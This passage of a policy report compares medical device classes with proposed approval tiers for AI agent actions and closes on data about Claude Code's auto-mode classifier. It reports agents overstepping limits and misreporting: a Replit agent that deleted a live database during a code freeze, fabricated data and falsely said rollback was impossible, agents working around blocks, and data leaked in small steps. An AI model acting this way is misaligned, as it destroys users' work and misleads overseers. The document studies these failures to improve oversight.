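Even a maker who followed Europe's older rules exactly could often avoid outside review, as van Drongelen, de Bruijn and colleagues found in *Apps under the medical devices legislation* (2019), a study for the Dutch health ministry. They collected 271 health apps between November 2017 and February 2018 and judged 56 of them to be medical devices. They then classified the 56 under both the old directive and the regulation that replaced it:

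| Class | Old directive | New regulation |
|---|---|---|
| I | 33 | 9 |
| IIa | 16 | 35 |
| IIb | 6 | 10 |
| III | 1 | 2 |

Of the 33 apps in class I, 24 moved to a higher class. One estimated the user's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years, and moved to IIa. Another calculated doses of a blood-thinning drug, and moved to IIb. The app that moved furthest, from I to III, calculates a score that predicts whether someone with chronic liver disease will die within three months. Doctors use that score to decide who gets priority for a donated liver, but under the old rules the app's maker could certify the app alone.

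The researchers, not the makers, assigned these classes, so the 24 apps are not evidence that makers cheated. They do show that the old rules gave too little weight to what people do with an app's information. The new rules may give it too much, since the researchers warned that a strict reading of Rule 11 could cover nearly every measuring device.

The Dutch study also found that makers erred in both directions. The researchers could find no CE mark, a maker's declaration that a product meets European rules, for 36 of the 56 devices. Four other apps carried the mark, but the researchers did not consider them devices. The maker of one had consulted a lawyer and official decision trees before deciding that it was a device. The imbalance could reflect either deliberate avoidance of the rules or ignorance of them, and the researchers may have missed the mark on some of the 36. They contacted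 16 makers and heard back from three, one of whom persuaded them that its heart-rate app was not a device.

Kyhlstedt argues that self-certification let weak products through, citing a 2020 review by Freeman and colleagues that found poor and variable performance in apps for assessing skin cancer risk. The old directive already required validated software and sound clinical data, so Kyhlstedt blames the lack of outside checks. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing these apps with similar ones that a notified body had examined. Some products from the old regime can stay on sale until the transition ends on 31 December 2028.

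### The dispute over Babylon's chatbot

Babylon Health, a London company, offered a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and suggested what might be wrong. MedCity News reported that the chatbot was "approved" as a class 1 device, which is misleading because makers certify class 1 devices themselves. According to Medical Brief, Babylon stated in its disclaimers that the chatbot's answers were not diagnoses or medical advice.

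David Watkins, a cancer consultant in the NHS, tested the chatbot on hypothetical patients and posted the results online under a pseudonym. In some tests it appeared to miss heart attacks despite obvious symptoms. Watkins said he had first alerted the company about three years before he revealed his identity in February 2020, according to Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020). The MHRA began looking into safety concerns in 2018. It replied to Watkins in August 2019, but he told Pulse he felt the measures needed to protect patients were not being put in place.

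Babylon acknowledged 20 genuine errors in 2,400 tests by Watkins, a rate of 0.8%. MedCity News reported that a panel had found those errors among 100 tests that Watkins had flagged, a rate of 20%. Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary patients, because Watkins was looking for failures and Babylon's own panel decided what counted as an error.

The regulator's view became public through a letter to Watkins dated 4 December 2020. Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’* attributes the letter to Duncan McPherson, the MHRA's clinical director for devices, and Johan Ordish, its head of software-related device technologies. They told Watkins that his concerns "are all valid and ones that we share". *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021), in *The Independent*, reported that they also said some of the issues fell outside the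 agency's remit. Babylon replied that the MHRA had made no public statement about its product's safety or compliance and had imposed no penalty.

Lintern also reported that Britain had dropped planned powers under which such chatbots would have counted as medical devices. This conflicts with the report that Babylon's chatbot was already in class I. The letter may have been referring to rules that would have put it in a higher class, since Babylon said it was applying for certification under the European regulations, although Brexit had made that certification unnecessary. The MHRA did not publicly find that Babylon had chosen the wrong class. Its letter shows that a regulator can share a critic's safety concerns about a product that stays on sale in the lowest class.

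Babylon also pointed out that no patient had reported harm. This is weak evidence, because a patient wrongly reassured by a chatbot has no reason to suspect it. Watkins found errors because he already knew the right answers. TNO (2019), a Dutch research organisation, found no public record of safety incidents with health apps that device law doesn't cover, but cautioned that users may not connect an incident with the app or know where to report it.

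### The American exemption for software a clinician can check

American law exempts some software from device regulation if a clinician can check its reasoning. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, interprets it. The maker must intend the software to meet all four criteria:

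1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

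The fourth criterion is a legal test of detectability, since someone who can see the basis for a recommendation has a chance to notice that it is wrong. Here, unlike in the IMDRF's table, detectability helps decide whether the software is a device at all. The seriousness of the illness matters less. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can be exempt if it shows the clinician its inputs, the clinical studies behind the ranking and how those studies match the patient. A program that ranks depression treatments is a device if it withholds the full studies. The insulin calculator from the IMDRF's examples is also a device under the guidance, because its user is a patient and the decision is urgent.

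The test is weak because it uses the word "intend". Van Laere and colleagues, following the legal scholars Evans and Ossorio, point out that a maker need not succeed in making its software reviewable. Their example is software that warns about drug interactions, which the FDA exempts if it draws on reliable sources. A doctor can look up the reason for each warning, but these programs often produce so many that doctors override most without much thought. The law treats an error as detectable if a clinician could check it, but a busy clinician may not. Nonbinding FDA guidance says that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the software's reasoning.

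The FDA loosened its reading in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had required software to offer a list of options, even where a clinician would consider only one of them appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, explains what changed:

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
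|---|---|---|
| Gives a clinician one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate | Device | Still a device in law, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements if the other criteria are met |
| Supports an urgent decision | Device | Device, though the reason now comes under criterion 4 |
| Advises patients or carers | Device | Device |

The change allows, for example, a program that suggests one specific approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history. It also allows a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis, provided the radiologist reviews it. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that software that reads the scan itself remains a regulated device.

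The old requirement was meant to counter automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. The FDA had argued that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. But adding inferior options to the list hardly helps a doctor, and developers had struggled to reconcile the requirement with good practice. Under the new condition, software can be wrong about whether only one option is appropriate, leaving the clinician with one confident recommendation and nothing to compare it with. Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so makers must decide for themselves when the condition applies.

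The FDA can reverse this choice without new legislation. DLA Piper notes that the agency may withdraw its leniency from a product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary. The agency has already changed its position once. National Law Review reports that it was still defending some of the stricter positions in January 2025, when it rejected a petition against them.

### Whether class predicts recalls

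If device classes track risk, they should also predict later problems such as recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* explains that class III, the highest of the three US classes, normally requires premarket approval, for which the maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Class II devices typically go through 510(k) clearance, for which the maker need only show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most class I products need no formal testing.

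The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009, all for faults with a reasonable chance of causing serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 71% had come through 510(k) clearance and 7% had been exempt from review. The 510(k) share is less damning given how many more devices take that lighter route. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA evaluated 13,199 class I and II submissions for 510(k) clearance, against 217 original applications for premarket approval. Recall rates per device would also be hard to interpret, because the devices that get the closest scrutiny are the ones whose failures do the most damage. Thirteen of the recalled devices were in class III but had still taken the lighter route, so a device's class did not reliably determine how closely the FDA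 reviewed it.

*Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared through 510(k) were later recalled, but it compared types of product within that route, not device classes. None of these studies examines software separately. Even if one did, recalls would be a poor measure of software errors, because a recall starts with someone noticing a fault.

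## Proposed tiers for the actions of AI agents

Medical device law gives a whole product one class, but most of the schemes for AI agents classify individual actions, because an agent may read a file, send an email and delete a database within a single task. Nearly all of these schemes rate how easily someone can undo an action, but few rate whether anyone would notice that it was a mistake.

### What the schemes measure

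AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes the simplest scheme, with three tiers based on impact and reversibility. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent takes them on its own. Notify actions are medium-risk, and the agent takes them while an operator is notified. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and a person must allow them first, so even a small action needs approval if its effect is permanent. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers in software at the gateway between the agent and its tools, which is more reliable than a written policy the agent is supposed to follow. If a reviewer does not answer in time, the request passes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

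Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, adds a fourth tier for actions that an agent must not take alone. In the paper's finance examples, an agent may read a balance freely, may pay a scheduled bill if it notifies the user, needs approval for a transfer above a threshold, and may not enter a contract. Bahidika also applied the tiers to 177 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and 41 of them (23%) fell in the forbidden tier. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exercise used the system's autonomy in place of reversibility and judged severity by the harm that had already happened, which nobody knows when an agent is about to act. Under the rubric, every case of tangible harm goes in the forbidden tier, so the 41 are just the cases with tangible harm. The paper later moves 15 of them to the notify tier because their autonomy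 was low, which contradicts the rubric.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose twelve classes of action for banks and other financial firms. They order the classes roughly by reversibility and consequence:

| Reversibility | Classes of action |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | A1 reading data; A2 analysing it |
| Fully reversible | A3 drafting for a person; A4 recommending |
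| Reversible | A5 writing internal notes and tickets |
| Semi-reversible | A6 merging code or closing a case |
| Hard to reverse | A7 contacting customers or other outsiders |
| Partially reversible | A8 limited transactions, such as blocking a card |
| Irreversible | A9 moving funds; A10 regulatory filings; A11 changing permissions or production systems |
| Amplifying | A12 creating other agents or giving them credentials |

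Each agent gets lists of permitted and prohibited classes, which a bank can compare with the agent's actual access rights. On this measure alone, Hsu and colleagues consider an agent that reads data without supervision safer than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, want to price insurance against agents' mistakes, so they need numbers. Their defaults for irreversibility include:

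| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Read, search or do a dry run | 0.00 |
| Write to a file under version control | 0.10 |
| Insert into a database with rollback | 0.20 |
| Write to a file with no saved versions | 0.60 |
| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Send an email | 0.80 |
| Commit a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Delete permanently | 1.00 |

Xu and colleagues tell deployers to override these defaults where backups or transaction logs change what is recoverable. Some defaults need overriding immediately. For example, overwriting a file that has no saved versions can permanently destroy the old contents, yet it scores lower than a reversible deletion.

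One proposal calculates an action's risk by multiplying its irreversibility score by a weighted sum of four other scores: how widely the action's effects spread, how uncertain the model is, when in the task the action comes, and how well the logs could show that the agent caused a loss. An action with zero irreversibility therefore has zero risk, whatever its other scores.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates the whole agent, as device law rates the whole product. It scores the agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reach across computer systems, reversibility, data sensitivity and blast radius (how many people an error could harm). The scores place the agent in one of three tiers, whose controls range from documentation and audit logs to third-party validation.

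*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) covers AI that writes, defends and tests software. It sets the highest permitted level of autonomy for each action using five criteria: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality (whether a competent person has time to review the action), verifiability (whether an independent check exists for the property at stake) and adversarial exposure (whether an attacker can influence the inputs). At level L1 the machine advises and a person acts. At L2 a person approves each action. At L3 the agent acts within limits that a person set in advance, and someone can stop it and later audits a sample of its actions. L4 is full autonomy, which requires easy reversal, low consequence, strong verifiability and low adversarial exposure.

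Singapore has the broadest framework. Its digital development ministry (MDDI) launched it on 22 January 2026, and *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), organisations should consider how much error their field can tolerate, the agent's access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of its actions, its autonomy and the complexity of the task. They should then define checkpoints that require human approval. FutureCIO adds that organisations should limit an agent's powers and tool access from the start. A list of factors can suit any industry, but two organisations could weigh them differently and assign the same action to different tiers.

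### Where detectability appears

Only Ghanem sorts actions by something like detectability, under the name verifiability. An action scores well if it can be checked without relying on the agent's own model, and best if the check is an ordinary software test or a mathematical proof. Verifiability is narrower than the chance that someone notices an error in time, which also depends on whether anyone runs the check and acts on the result.

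Hsu and colleagues also measure detection, but to test reviewers. One of their autonomy tiers requires a person to approve every material action. An agent belongs in that tier only if the approval log shows people taking time, editing some proposals and rejecting others. If people accept everything by reflex, the agent moves to the next tier up, whatever its settings. Like Reid and colleagues, they would also plant errors, in the form of wrong proposals that the system intercepts before they take effect. This measures the share of errors that reviewers stop, but not how many of the errors they miss are discovered later.

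The timing score of Xu and colleagues should reflect whether someone can still catch an error before the irreversible step. Their algorithm calculates it from the action's position in the run, so step nine of ten scores 0.9 even if nobody is watching. Their labelling guide instead gives earlier irreversible actions more weight. Another score measures how well someone could use the logs to trace a loss to the agent. This resembles detectability, but easier tracing raises the risk score. That suits an insurer, who pays only for losses that somebody can prove. It is backwards for oversight, because an error that nobody could trace would receive less checking.

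| Scheme | What it rates | How it combines the ratings | Closest measure to detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Each action | High risk or irreversibility is enough to require approval | None |
| Bahidika | Each action | Stakes and reversibility together set the tier | None |
| Hsu and colleagues | Twelve classes of action | No combined score | Reviewers' catch rate |
| Xu and colleagues | Each action, then the whole run | Irreversibility times a weighted sum | Timing |
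| Liu and colleagues | The whole agent | The highest of twelve scores | None |
| Ghanem | Each action | Separate conditions for each level | Verifiability |
| Singapore, as Mayer Brown summarises it | The planned use of an agent | The organisation decides | None |

Errors in the ledger entry from the opening section are easy to correct, but almost nobody notices them. Hsu and colleagues would probably class the entry as a reversible internal write, and Xu and colleagues would give it about 0.20. Ghanem's rule would limit the agent to advising, because the entry has high consequence and low verifiability. AWS's scheme would also catch it if the team rates impact as if nobody will correct the error.

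### Averages, maximums and a rule for irreversible actions

Liu and colleagues illustrate their scheme with seven typical agents, whose scores show what different ways of combining ratings do:

| Agent | Average of twelve scores | Highest score | Reversibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous business agent | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent that uses outside tools | 2.08 | 3 | 2 |
| Physical agent | 1.92 | 3 | 3 |
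| Decision support | 1.42 | 3 | 1 |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Code autocomplete | 1.17 | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 2 | 1 |

The physical agent represents machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. It has the top score for autonomy, authority, blast radius and reversibility, but it does not supervise other agents, connects to few systems and has few ways to leak data. Its low scores in those areas pull its average below that of an office agent that uses outside tools. With twelve dimensions, raising one score from 1 to 3 adds only 0.17 to the average, so averaging can hide almost any single danger.

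Liu and colleagues therefore put an agent in the top tier if any score is 3. They still use the average to help separate the low tier from the medium one, but it never changes the result. The low tier requires a 1 on every dimension, so an agent with an average of 1.5 or more is already excluded.

Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because each extra dimension gives an agent another way into the top tier. If each dimension independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, the top tier would hold 27% of agents when there are three dimensions and 72% when there are twelve. In the examples, a system that only answers questions for decision-makers is in the top tier with the surgical robot because the system's data may be sensitive. Sensitive data calls for tighter access, which is a different remedy from approving every action. None of the seven agents is in the low tier. Liu and colleagues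 accept this strictness to avoid missing a serious danger, but a tier that holds most agents gives little guidance on where to focus attention.

A third option is to require prior approval whenever an action is irreversible and to consider no other factor. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) supports something close to this with a mathematical proof that neither detection nor reversal can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is close to assuming the conclusion. That assumption is accurate for review after the action. However, the proof shows only that something must prevent the harm, not that a human approver would.

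Of the seven examples, this rule would select only the physical agent, and nobody can approve each turn of a steering wheel. When a decision must be made faster than a competent person can make it, Ghanem would either set limits in advance or not automate. The rule also depends on a single rating being right. Liu and colleagues rated their transaction agent, which makes purchases and pays claims, 1 for reversibility (fully reversible). But Hsu and colleagues class moving funds as irreversible, and Xu and colleagues give a committed transaction a score of 0.90.

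Reading data is also hard to place in a tier, because nobody can take back a disclosure. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk of real agent actions from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, higher than the 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, give all reading a risk of zero.

Xu and colleagues' multiplication does work well in a ten-step example in which an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then migrates a live database. Eight steps score zero, the edit to the program scores 0.081 and the migration scores 0.621. The mean is 0.070, which makes the run look safe. They blend the mean with the score of the riskiest steps to get 0.290 for the whole run, which helps to price insurance. The migration's score is the useful one for oversight because it shows which step needs a person's attention.

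They also compared two ways of triggering a check on 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents. Stepping in at every deletion, database command or financial action affected 25.7% of runs, and the worst 5% still lost an average of $5,018. Stepping in only when the expected saving exceeded the cost affected 18.8% and reduced that average loss to $3,069. This favours comparing savings with costs over using a list of dangerous commands, but the same model estimates the losses and triggers the checks, so the comparison is partly circular.

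The better rule seems to be that an action needs prior approval if it is irreversible and could do more than trivial harm, or if its errors are harmful and people are unlikely to notice them.

### When the checker fails on the same tasks as the agent

AWS puts an automatic filter before its human reviewers, and Ghanem allows agents more autonomy where an independent check exists. Such a check is less useful if it fails on the same tasks as the agent.

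Let b be the chance that the agent makes an error on a given task, and m the chance that the checker misses the error. Both vary from task to task. Ghanem, drawing on work from the 1980s about duplicate software, gives the chance that an error escapes as

average of b × average of m + covariance of b and m.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is zero if the checker does no worse on tasks where the agent struggles, and positive if both struggle with the same tasks. The formula assumes that the agent and checker fail independently on a given task, so a quirk they share could make the result even worse.

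Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks, and a checker built on the same model reviews them all. The numbers are hypothetical:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent's error rate | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Checker's miss rate | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Errors | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Errors that escape | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Multiplying the two averages predicts that 2% of tasks, or 200, will have an error that the checker misses. The actual number is 400, and the covariance accounts for the other 200. A different kind of checker that missed 25% of errors on easy and hard tasks alike would let through fewer errors, only 250, even though its average miss rate is worse.

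Ghanem proposes measuring the link by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from other sources. Here the ratio is 40% to 20%, or 2. A test that planted errors evenly across the tasks would therefore understate the checker's miss rate on the agent's errors, reporting 20% instead of 40%.

Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has measured this ratio for a builder, a defender and a tester that all share one model, so the case rests on related experiments. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous, but majority votes among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among five programs achieved less than half of the gain in reliability that independent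 failures would have allowed.

Buying a checking model from another company may help less than expected, because companies train their models on much of the same public code. Ordinary test software does not share a model's blind spots, but it checks only for the faults its programmers thought of. Human reviewers can also be swayed by the machine's judgement, so Ghanem wants them to record their own before they see it.

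### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building as an experiment. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. The agent also fabricated data, according to *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

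Lemkin himself revealed the deletion, questioning the agent and describing its answers on X on 18 July. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent's admission that it had "violated your explicit trust and instructions". According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The model produced that text when Lemkin asked for a reason, and it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

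The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then found that "the rollback did work", according to a post that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup, and Ghanem credits a snapshot on the platform. These accounts are compatible if Lemkin started a rollback to a stored copy. AI-generated text in the OECD entry nevertheless describes the data loss as permanent.

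NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said users could restore a backup with one click. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that covers "any database changes". If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. An agent's statement about whether an action can be reversed should therefore carry no weight, either in choosing a tier beforehand or in responding afterwards. The fabricated data was a separate danger, because made-up records are harder to notice than missing ones.

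In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database and its backups. Xu and colleagues cite a report that this took nine seconds. At that speed, a tier that notifies someone and lets them cancel the action would have helped little.

Both agents deleted a production database, so the difference in reversibility came from what survived elsewhere. Xu and colleagues score a deletion with a way to restore the data at 0.70 on their scale, and a permanent one at 1.00. Ghanem makes a similar distinction for cutting off a live server. The agent may do so within preset limits if someone has tested automatic restoration, and otherwise needs approval. Before counting an action as reversible, a company should test restoring a copy and check that the agent's credentials don't give access to that copy.

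Most of the schemes would have required approval for the Replit deletion. It is high-risk under AWS's rule and high-consequence under Ghanem's. Liu and colleagues put coding assistants with access to live systems in their top tier, although that rates the assistant rather than the command. The finance scheme is less clear. None of the examples for its twelve classes is a deletion, so a deployer could classify the Replit deletion as either a reversible internal write or an irreversible change to a production system.

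The code freeze was an instruction to the agent that the software did not enforce, so better classification would not have been enough. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes limit what an agent can reach and make its mistakes easier to reverse, without requiring anyone to read more approval requests.

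### Small steps that add up

A scheme that rates one action at a time can allow every step of a harmful sequence. Bahidika calls this tier laundering, although nobody has to intend it. In the paper's example, an agent reads a file of credentials and then sends data out in 25 small web requests. Each step belongs in one of the two lightest tiers, but together they leak sensitive data, which should need approval or be forbidden.

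Several agents can also divide an action between them. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent retrieving data, another preparing a transaction and a third submitting it. They would record the combined action as well as the separate ones, and test the system as a whole. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier of any member, but this does not solve the problem, because the group can do things that no member can do alone. Under their rule, three medium-tier agents would stay in the medium tier even if together they could empty an account.

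One of Bahidika's remedies is an action budget, which caps how much an agent may spend, or how many changes it may make, before a person renews its authority. A budget would catch a payment split to stay under an approval limit. Bahidika also outlines a program that counts changes, outside contacts and sensitive reads during a session, and compares recent actions with known harmful patterns. The program then assigns the next action the strictest tier that results from any of these tests.

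Bahidika has not tested the program. Its counters run for the whole session, so once one passes its limit, every later action needs approval, even reading a file, which would make approval fatigue more likely. The program could also miss a sequence of actions that someone spreads over many sessions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends nested limits on files, network access, request rates and spending. These restrict the total damage without anyone having to recognise a pattern, but they also block some useful work.

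### How many real actions are irreversible

In a February 2026 study of 998,481 tool calls (single requests by an agent to use a tool), Anthropic found that 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

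Claude made these judgements from the limited context around each call. That context did not always show whether an action was real or part of a test, and it often would not have shown whether backups existed, so the Replit and PocketOS deletions might have looked identical. Anthropic also examined each call separately, so 25 small requests that together leaked sensitive data could have counted as 25 harmless actions.

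The share of irreversible actions also depends on the kind of work. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes most edits easy to undo. Long tasks with many edits also weigh heavily in a sample of individual calls. An agent that makes 2,000 calls a day would generate 16 approval requests if 0.8% were irreversible. The same agent at a payments company where the share was 10% would generate 200. A company therefore needs to count its own agents' actions before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

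People were also less involved in harder work. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The effects of small steps can also accumulate most in long tasks.

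## Claude Code: human approval tested against an automatic check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the developer to approve almost every action. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions instead. In August it made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, citing an experiment in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic's data allows an unusually direct comparison of human and automatic checks on an agent, although the company was testing its own product.

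### From one prompt per action to three tiers

Under the old default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as "purposefully conservative", the developer had to approve every file write and every Bash command. Bash is a program that runs typed commands, which can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. The old scheme in effect had two tiers, with reading allowed without approval and nearly everything else needing it first, so correcting a typo produced the same kind of prompt as deleting a database.

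Auto mode has three tiers, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*:

| Tier | Actions | Check before the action runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and specific commands the user has already allowed | None |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | None, because version control lets the developer review the changes |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | A classifier allows or blocks the action |

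The second tier relies on reversibility. Version control keeps earlier versions of each file and can list every changed line, so a developer can find and undo a bad edit, but nothing requires the developer to look. A subtle bug in an edited file is like the ledger entry from the opening section, easy to correct but hard to notice. Auto mode does not check edits in this tier, so the developer's own tests and code review have to catch the bug.

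### What the classifier looks for

The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also removes what the tools return, because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

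By default, the classifier blocks many irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists destroying files that existed before the session, mass-deleting cloud storage, and force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared copy of the code. When a command could discard unsaved changes to the project, Claude Code first checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. This is better than giving each type of command a fixed irreversibility score, because the same command can be harmless in one folder and destroy a day's work in another.

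The classifier treats the project folder as trusted, along with the remote copies of the project that Claude Code had on record when the session began. It treats every other destination as external until someone lists it as trusted, even if it belongs to the same company.

The user's request can then change the result. Anthropic sorts the classifier's rules into four levels:

1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user has asked for. The built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders.
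2. Soft denials block destructive actions unless an exception or a specific request applies.
3. Exceptions override soft denials for actions that are normally harmless.
4. A direct request for the exact action overrides any remaining soft denial.

Auto mode is designed to stop the agent from going beyond its instructions, and it gives much less protection to a developer who asks for the wrong thing. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does, even though the force-push is equally hard to undo in both cases.

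Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until that person lifts the restriction. This is an improvement on the code freeze in the Replit case, which no software enforced. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

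Several of the classifier's rules block actions that would make later errors harder to notice, although detectability is not one of its criteria. They stop the agent from disabling logs, switching off automated tests or removing a test that guards a security feature. The rule against removing such a test probably has limited reach, because ordinary edits inside the project never go to the classifier. It could still apply if the agent removed the test through a shell command or tried to publish the change.

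When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way. Salerno and colleagues see this as a problem in permission systems generally, because a user who refuses one action may want to rule out the whole approach, but the agent will look for another path to the same result. Anthropic tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, regardless of what the agent says.

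### False alarms and misses

In March 2026 Anthropic reported how the classifier performed on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The second was 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for instance by using a password it came across. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

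The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model processes the same material again, this time generating reasoning before its decision.

| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

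The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 810 false alarms and let through about one more dangerous action. It would be worth having unless one missed dangerous action did more harm than roughly 800 false alarms.

The stricter filter's false alarms add up, even though each one usually requires only a retry by the agent. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 actions, and the prompts that auto mode was meant to remove would return. At 0.4%, reaching the limit would take about 5,000 actions.

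The 17% miss rate is the most informative of the March figures but the least precise. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the figure may not hold for those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. This does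 not settle how many people approve actions that carefully.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

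The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from these numbers:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
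| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom row of cases shows how much a person would add as a backup to the classifier. People refused 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the classifier missed were therefore also harder for people to catch, though the 5% is a rough figure because it is based on only six refusals. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

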